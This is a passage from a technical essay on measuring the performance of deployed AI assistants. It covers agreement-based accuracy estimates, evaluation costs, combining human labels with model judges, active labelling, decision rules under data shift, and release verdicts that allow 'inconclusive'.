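which is the same as 2c₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1). Writing d₁₂ for 2c₁₂ − 1, and likewise for the other pairs, gives

2a₁ − 1 = √(d₁₂d₁₃/d₂₃)

If models 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%, the right-hand side is √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, so we can calculate without any labeled answers that model 1 is right 90% of the time.

The calculation works only if the models make their errors independently. Suppose a quarter of the questions now concern the recall, and all three models get every one of them wrong in the same way. Model 1's accuracy drops to 67.5%. But the models agree on all the recall questions, so the three rates of agreement rise to about 81%, 75% and 72%, and the formula's estimate of Model 1's accuracy rises to 92%. The safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did share mistakes of this kind.

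Even if models' errors are independent, you can't tell good models from bad ones by how often they agree. Models that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time agree exactly as often as models that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Taking the positive square root assumes that the models do better than chance.

Any formula must rely on such assumptions. Suppose the assistant tells every customer with a recalled product to expect a refund. The shop's policy might be to give refunds or to send replacements. The questions, the replies, the confidence and the agreement between models can be identical in both cases. A method that uses only these has to give the same estimate in both, so it is wrong in at least one. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the conversations, such as the policy or the refund records.

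Recent methods by Li and by Landesberg and Narayan reserve part of their budget for trusted labels rather than relying on label-free estimates alone. In a comparison by Li, three monitors that used only the cheap judge's scores missed the system's decline in at least 92% of runs. Li had designed the decline so that the cheap judge couldn't detect it, so the result shows how badly such monitors do when their assumption fails, but not how often it fails. Label-free estimates are still an inexpensive way to decide which conversations to check. If confidence or agreement suddenly falls on one topic, the shop has good reason to have staff read a sample of those conversations, but it learns very little if neither falls.

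### What practitioners told NIST

NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4, by Rao, Keller and colleagues) in March 2026. The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It records what people in the field find difficult about monitoring. It does not measure how accurate any method is, and the workshop participants were not a random sample of companies.

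Many of the participants' difficulties arise before they try to attribute a change. They asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and how large a deviation should prompt a team to act. They said it was often unclear what to do after an anomaly. One called recording the uncertainty of monitoring results extremely important and "in fact, ignored". Without a baseline or a record of uncertainty, a team can't tell a real fall in its score from noise, let alone whether the judge or the system caused it.

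Participants also said they lacked reliable labels, meaning correct answers to compare outputs with. Dolin and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, write that labels are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after release, and conclude that researchers should look for methods that need fewer of them. Some participants asked how human annotation and model judges should work together as usage grows, and NIST (2026) lists the balance between the two as an open question.

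Li's detection delays partly answer how often to monitor for changes in the judge. The more lenient judge took about 500 outputs to detect, which corresponds to about 100 anchor grades. With 20,000 conversations a month, the shop would reach 500 outputs within a day. A business with 20 conversations a day would need almost four weeks if it regraded one anchor for every five conversations. But the anchors don't depend on new traffic, so the smaller business can regrade 100 of them every week.

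## How cost and field reliability decide the choice of method

Regrading 100 anchors a week takes 100 judge calls, which may cost a business a few dollars, but it only reveals whether the judge has changed. To measure how well the assistant is doing, the business can have staff grade 100 new conversations, which may cost several hundred dollars.

### What evaluations cost

Running agents can be the largest expense in an evaluation. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 to run each agent once, for a total of 21,730 attempts by agents built on nine models, across nine benchmarks. Hugging Face's article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the median cost of running one agent on 50 SWE-bench Verified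 tasks at $163, with costs per task ranging from 8 cents to $32. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives more recent prices of several hundred dollars for one pass through the full SWE-bench Verified, and over $2,200 for the full SWE-bench Multimodal with the most expensive of three models.

Published costs can be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated the cost of runs from their logs. One run came to $41.76, while the leaderboard listed $489.29, because the two calculations differed in how they counted text the provider had stored from earlier calls. The paper's figures cover only model use, not hosting or human review.

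A team can save money by stopping agents early, but this may bias the result. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes its measured capability. A low limit is fine if customers will work under the same limit.

Judge calls are cheap when outputs are short, but long outputs cost far more to judge. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or 4 cents each. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 research papers, which costs about $8,000 in model use with OpenAI's o1, or $400 per paper. Hugging Face puts grading at $66 per paper with o3-mini as judge and about $830 with o1, so grading with o1 would cost about twice as much as the reproduction attempts.

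Human grading has drawbacks beyond the hourly rate. *EuroExec* (2026), which used expert evaluators to test language models on executives' decisions, points out that another group of evaluators would give different numbers. When a new model appears, the original experts may no longer be available, so the organisation can't simply add the model to the old results.

Delay and wrong decisions cost money too. Suppose each conversation the online shop's assistant fails to resolve costs $4 of staff time (an invented figure). With 20,000 conversations a month, each percentage point of the resolution rate is worth $800 a month. Keeping a version 5 points worse than the alternative costs $4,000 a month, whether the shop chose it by mistake or is still waiting for better data. A $1,000 evaluation can easily pay for itself, but only if its result could change what the shop does.

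### Paying for a lead that may be chance

Srinivasan and Menzies compared 34 agent runs on 48 SWE-bench tasks. The most accurate run cost $170.78 and solved seven more tasks than one that cost $34.16, a lead of 14.6 points. After allowing for the number of pairs they compared, they could not rule out that this lead was due to chance. Across seven benchmarks, they then listed the runs that no cheaper run matched in accuracy. In 27 of 35 steps from one such run to the next more expensive one, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

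The expensive agent may still be worth buying. It solved seven more tasks for an extra $137, or about $20 per extra task. If an engineer would need an hour for each of those tasks, the extra cost is probably justified even though the lead isn't significant. The best of 34 runs was probably lucky, so its true lead may be smaller. If the true lead is a third of the measured one, each extra task costs about $59, which may still be less than the cost of an hour of the engineer's time.

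A team can find a good agent without running every candidate on every task. In successive halving, the team gives each agent the same small budget, drops the worse half and repeats this with the remaining agents. In replays of the recorded SWE-bench results, the target was to pick, 80% of the time, an affordable agent that could not be distinguished in the data from the best affordable one. Successive halving reached this target at 6.6% of the cost of running every agent on every task. The target is lenient, because on the benchmark SciCode no two runs were distinguishable and any affordable agent met it. The replays also assumed that the team knew the cost of each task in advance. The advantage over simpler methods shrank without that knowledge, or when only the very best agent counted as a success.

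A team can also leave out tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails. Ndzomga kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. With the best selection methods, the correlation between the short and full rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. Predictions of the actual scores were less robust, explaining 90% of the variance in the easiest test but only 65% when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold. A short benchmark is therefore better for ranking many agents than for estimating their scores. It may also fail to separate two agents with similar scores, since in earlier replays it took 90% of SWE-bench Verified to reach the same decisions as the full benchmark.

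### A thousand dollars to spend

Suppose the shop has $1,000 to estimate its resolution rate. A human label costs $5 and a judge call costs 2 cents (both prices are invented). The true rate is 50%, and the labels come from current conversations. The table shows the typical error in percentage points for two judges, one with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and one with 0.95 for both.

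| What the shop buys | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| 200 labels | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50,000 judge calls, no correction | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 labels and 12,500 calls, prediction-powered inference | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| The same, tuned variant | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| The same, Rogan-Gladen | 5.3 | 2.0 |

With 50,000 calls, the weaker judge has a random error of 0.2 points but a bias of 10 points. The stronger judge has no bias here because its wrong passes and wrong fails cancel at a true pass rate of 50%. At a true pass rate of 80%, its uncorrected score would be 3 points too low, and the shop would need labels to detect the error.

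For the combined purchase, 150 of the 12,500 calls go to conversations that people also grade. The variance of prediction-powered inference with the weaker judge is

0.24/12,350 + 0.19/150 = 0.0013

where 0.24 is the variance of the judge's verdicts and 0.19 the variance of its errors. The square root is 3.6 points, so the shop gains nothing over 200 labels. With the stronger judge, the variance of the errors falls to 0.05 and the typical error to 1.9 points. To reach that with labels alone, the shop would need about 700 labels, which would cost $3,500.

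The 12,500 calls are more than the shop needs. For the tuned variant, the variance is

θ(1 − θ)[(1 − r²)/m + r²/M]

for m labels and M judge calls in total, where r is again the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. At a price ratio of 250, the best number of calls per label is √(250r²/(1 − r²)). That is about 12 for the weaker judge. The shop should then buy 191 labels and 2,250 calls, which brings the error down from 3.2 to 2.9 points. For the stronger judge, 177 labels and 5,750 calls give 1.7 points. In both cases, the shop spends nearly 90% or more of its money on people, although a judge call costs so much less.

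### Why a judge rarely replaces most of the labels

With unlimited judge calls, the tuned variant is as precise as a random sample with 1/(1 − r²) times as many human labels. The factor is 1.6 for the weaker judge and 5.3 for the stronger one. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can beat this factor if the grades are pass or fail and people label a random sample. It also shows that the factor cannot exceed 2 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the system succeeds at its task.

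A judge that is good enough for a mediocre system may save little once the system is excellent. In the budget example, the stronger judge's factor exceeds 2 because the judge is right 95% of the time while the assistant succeeds only half of the time. If the assistant improves until it resolves 95% of conversations, the same judge's factor drops to 1.8. The judge then correctly fails 95% of the 5% of conversations that went badly and wrongly fails 5% of the 95% that went well. Each group makes up 4.75% of all conversations, so half of the judge's fails are false alarms.

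Dorner and colleagues intend the result for newly released models that may be better than any available judge. The limit rises if grading is easier than doing the task. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system can save up to a factor of 4. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, pass-or-fail verdicts gave a factor above 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of verdicts, the factor also slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Newer judges may do better on the same material, but the theorem applies to them too.

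A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the assistant resolves 95% of conversations and a judge passes 95% of them at random. The judge and staff then agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of conversations, and the judge's average is exactly right. But its verdicts contain no information about which conversations were resolved, so r is zero and the shop needs as many labels as it would without the judge.

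*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. If information from outside the sample gives an evaluator good reason to assume limits on those rates, fewer labels may be enough, but wrong limits would bias the result.

### Choosing which cases to label

People could concentrate on the conversations where the judge is most likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, developed a method for this. The evaluator labels each case with a probability π that depends on the judge's uncertainty. If f is the judge's grade and y the human one, each case contributes

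f + (y − f)/π if someone labels it, and f otherwise

to the average. Dividing by π makes up for similar cases that nobody labelled, so the estimate is unbiased as long as π is never zero.

When labels are few, the variance is roughly proportional to the average of e/π, where e is the judge's error rate on a kind of case and π is the probability that a person labels it. Suppose half of all conversations are easy and half are hard, and the judge is wrong about 4% of the easy ones and 36% of the hard ones. The best π is proportional to √e, so people should label hard conversations three times as often as easy ones. But if the judge's reported uncertainty is reversed between the two kinds, people will label the easy ones three times as often. The table compares the number of labels each rule needs with the number random labelling needs for the same precision.

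| Labelling rule | Doubts in the right place | Doubts in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| By uncertainty alone | 20% fewer | 87% more |
| An even blend with random labelling | 15% fewer | 28% more |

Choosing which items to label partly by model uncertainty and partly at random keeps most of the gain from uncertainty-based selection and removes most of the risk. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes a survey in which selecting by uncertainty did worse than selecting at random, and proposes using data to estimate how far to blend the two.

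Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, question how much it helps in practice to use uncertainty to decide which cases to label. They tested labelling rules on politeness ratings, wine reviews, a post-election survey and an artificial data set. A rule that settled on a constant labelling probability gave intervals about as narrow as Zrnic and Candès's blended rule, and slightly narrower ones on two of the four data sets. They also prove that a constant probability is best in the long run among rules that don't look at the current case. Such rules can't send the hard cases to people, so the proof leaves open whether looking at the case helps. On these four data sets, looking at the case made little difference.

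Random labelling is a sensible default. The shop should depart from it only if its old labels show that the judge's errors are concentrated where its uncertainty is high.

### Auditing passes and fails at different rates

When failures are rare, the judge's verdict itself can tell staff where to look. Take the assistant that resolves 95% of conversations and the judge that is right 95% of the time. The judge fails 9.5% of conversations, and half of those are truly bad. Among the 90.5% it passes, fewer than 0.3% are bad. Staff grade 100 random conversations from each group, without seeing the verdict, and the shop computes

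failure rate = 0.095 × (share of bad ones among fails) + 0.905 × (share of bad ones among passes)

The standard error is 0.7 points, compared with 1.5 for 200 labels drawn at random from all conversations. The shop would need about 1,050 random labels to get the error down to 0.7. The saving exceeds the theorem's factor of 2 because the theorem assumes that people label a uniform sample.

The estimate also stays unbiased if the judge's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.5, because staff still see a random sample of each group. Its standard error rises to 1.5 points, about the same as for a plain random sample.

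The shop can't easily confirm the method's small error from its own data. The 100 passed conversations that staff read have a 76% chance of containing no bad one. In that case, by the rule of three, up to 3% of all passed conversations could still be bad, which would add 2.7 points to the failure rate. A shop that must guarantee a low failure rate should have staff read more of the passed conversations.

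Other combined designs also use a cheap method on everything and an expensive one on a sample. Their savings are often smaller than they first appear. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, the savings fell from a factor of 14 to about 10 once every system had its own check labels.

### Three rules for choosing under uncertainty

The budget example assumed that the labels came from current conversations. If the shop has to rely on old labels, the best method depends on what has changed since, and the shop may not know. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) describes several criteria for such decisions. Three of them are easy to apply here:

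- Least expected error: give each condition a probability and choose the method with the lowest average error.
- Least worst-case error: choose the method whose largest error is smallest. Decision theorists call this minimax.
- Least regret: for each condition, subtract the error of the best method in that condition, and choose the method whose largest difference is smallest.

In the earlier comparison of four methods under three conditions (no shift, prevalence shift and grader shift), using 200 fresh labels gave an error of 3.5 points in every condition. This method is the best choice under both the worst-case rule and the regret rule, where its largest regret is 0.4 points. Under the expected-error rule, prediction-powered inference with old labels is better only if the chance of no shift is above about 95%, so a team that can afford 200 fresh labels has little need for a decision rule.

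The choice is harder if the shop has 200 old labels and can afford only 25 fresh ones. An estimate from the 25 fresh labels alone has an error of 10 points in every condition. The last column assumes a 50% chance of no shift, 40% of prevalence shift and 10% of grader shift. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Method | Largest error | Largest regret | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
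| 25 fresh labels | 10.0 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Raw judge | 20.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, old labels | 10.5 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, old labels | 17.2 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

Each rule selects a different method. The worst-case rule selects fresh labels. The regret rule selects prediction-powered inference, because it is within 4.6 points of the best method in every condition. The expected-error rule selects Rogan-Gladen, because prevalence shift is fairly likely and grader shift is not.

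The shop doesn't need exact probabilities to use the expected-error rule. Between the two corrections, Rogan-Gladen has the lower expected error if

chance of prevalence shift > 25% + 0.85 × chance of grader shift

If the shop is confident that the chance of grader shift is at most 10% and the chance of prevalence shift is at least 35%, Rogan-Gladen is better throughout that range.

### For and against planning for the worst

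Worst-case rules are attractive when nobody can estimate the probabilities. The shop may have seen one product recall and two judge updates, too few to estimate how often they happen. These rules are also attractive when harm grows faster than error. If an overestimate of 3 points has no consequences but one of 15 points leads the shop to release a version that gives dangerous advice, a low average error can hide the error that matters. Developers can also sometimes cause the worst condition themselves, because repeatedly adjusting a system to raise its score from a known judge will probably produce outputs that the judge overrates.

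The main objection, also visible in the table, is that choosing the 25 fresh labels over prediction-powered inference improves the shop's worst result by only half a point but raises its error by 6.9 points if nothing has shifted. Few managers would accept that unless they thought grader shift very likely, and a choice made for that reason still depends on estimating probabilities.

The result also depends on which conditions are on the list, because leaving one off amounts to giving it a probability of zero. If someone adds the possibility that staff can't recognise bad advice, the fresh labels lose their guarantee.

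A stranger defect of the regret rule is that adding a method it rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose the shop can't get fresh labels and must choose between the two corrections. The rule picks prediction-powered inference, whose largest regret is 4.6 points, over Rogan-Gladen, whose largest regret is 6.7. Then a vendor offers a method with errors of 12 points without a shift, 3.5 under prevalence shift and 25 under grader shift. The rule would never select this method, but it lowers the best available error under prevalence shift from 5.8 to 3.5 points. That raises the largest regret of prediction-powered inference to 6.9, so the rule switches to Rogan-Gladen.

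For routine decisions, a shop can reasonably use expected error with rough probabilities and then check that the worst case is tolerable. The mine study's rule for the 5% quantile is another compromise, since it accounts for bad outcomes without basing the choice on the single worst one. Where a failure could injure people, the shop should give the worst case more weight and spend its money on fresh labels first.

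### Verdicts that allow "inconclusive"

Many decisions compare an estimate with a threshold. Suppose the shop will release a version only if it resolves at least 75% of conversations. Staff grade 200 conversations and find that 80% were resolved. The 95% interval runs from 74.5% to 85.5%, so the true rate may be below the threshold. If staff graded 400 conversations and got the same result, the interval would run from 76.1% to 83.9%, entirely above the threshold.

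*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a rule for evaluating AI systems that advise doctors. A system passes a criterion if the whole 95% interval lies on the right side of the limit, and fails if the whole interval lies on the wrong side. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive", meaning that the test set is too small. The criteria cover four areas: stability when the same patient's data look slightly different, accuracy across patient groups, sensitivity to the alarm threshold, and practical matters such as speed. The framework also checks whether predictions match patients' needs, but doesn't use that result to block a release.

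The framework has eight criteria that can block a release. Eight independent tests at the 5% level would have a 34% chance of at least one false result, so the framework applies a standard correction for multiple tests. On 99,492 hospital records of diabetes patients, small random changes to the data flipped only 0.04% of decisions, well below the 5% limit. But the area under the curve differed by 0.262 between patient groups, against a limit of 0.05, and moving the alarm threshold changed up to 49% of decisions, against a limit of 10%. On a health survey of 4,096 people, the framework returned inconclusive verdicts.

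The interval rule is more convincing than the limits, which Bellibatlu and colleagues describe as starting values that users should adjust. The limit for the alarm threshold looks too strict, because the test moves the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. That will change many decisions for any model whose risk scores are spread over that range, even if the scores are accurate. The pass for stability is weak evidence, because the test added random noise to the numbers, and a hospital that changes its coding system alters the data in quite different ways.

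A team should decide in advance what it will do after an inconclusive verdict. If the shop keeps the old version, "inconclusive" has the same effect as "fail", and the shop will often lose good versions. With 200 labels, a version that truly resolves 80% passes the 75% limit only about 42% of the time. Raising that chance of passing to 80% takes about 500 labels. If the shop wants to add labels and test again, it should fix the size of the second sample beforehand or use a test that allows constant checking, such as the bets on the anchors.

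The interval covers only random error. In the budget example, 50,000 calls to the weaker judge give an interval from 59.6% to 60.4%, which clearly passes the 55% limit even though the true rate is 50%. If the shop knows that the judge may be off by 10 points either way, it should widen the interval by 10 points on each side. The verdict then becomes inconclusive, and more judge calls won't change it.

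### Which method for which situation

The table assumes that the evaluator has already defined the result to measure and the population it applies to.

| Situation | Method to start with | Evidence behind it | What would overturn the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records show whether the system succeeded | Exact check, tested on known successes and failures | Chen traced one fault and regraded 4,320 attempts without human graders | The system finds valid solutions that the check rejects |
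| Staff can grade recent conversations, and the shop needs the actual rate | Random human labels, with a judge and the tuned variant to add precision | The proofs by Chen, Lu and colleagues and by Dorner and colleagues | Staff can't recognise bad outputs, or the judge's verdicts barely correlate with theirs |
| No new labels, the judge is unchanged, and the share of good outputs may have moved | Rogan-Gladen with old labels | Simulations by Lee and colleagues | The judge's error rates have changed, for example because of new topics |
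| The supplier may update the judge | Anchors, then recalibration on recent conversations | Li's simulated judge changes and Sunkavalli's five pairs of models | The judge changes only on kinds of output that the anchors don't include |
| Many candidate agents and a small budget | Successive halving, or tasks of medium difficulty | Replays by Srinivasan and Menzies and by Ndzomga | The leading agents are close together, or the buyer needs a score and not just a ranking |
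| Two similar agents on a fixed set of tasks | Repeated paired runs on the same machines | The 60,000 attempts by Bjarnason and colleagues | The claim extends to new tasks, which requires more tasks |
| A hospital adopts a model tested elsewhere | A sample of its own patients, with "inconclusive" as a possible verdict | Differences between sites in the sepsis studies | The model's own alarms influence which patients get a diagnosis |
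| The question is whether a tool helps people | Randomised trial | Developers in METR's first trial felt faster but were slower | People avoid the control group, or the important effects appear after the trial |
| Failures are rare but severe | Deliberate search for failures, plus a random sample to limit the rate | The rule of three: 300 clean conversations still allow a rate of 1% | The tolerable rate is far below 3 divided by the number of conversations staff can read |
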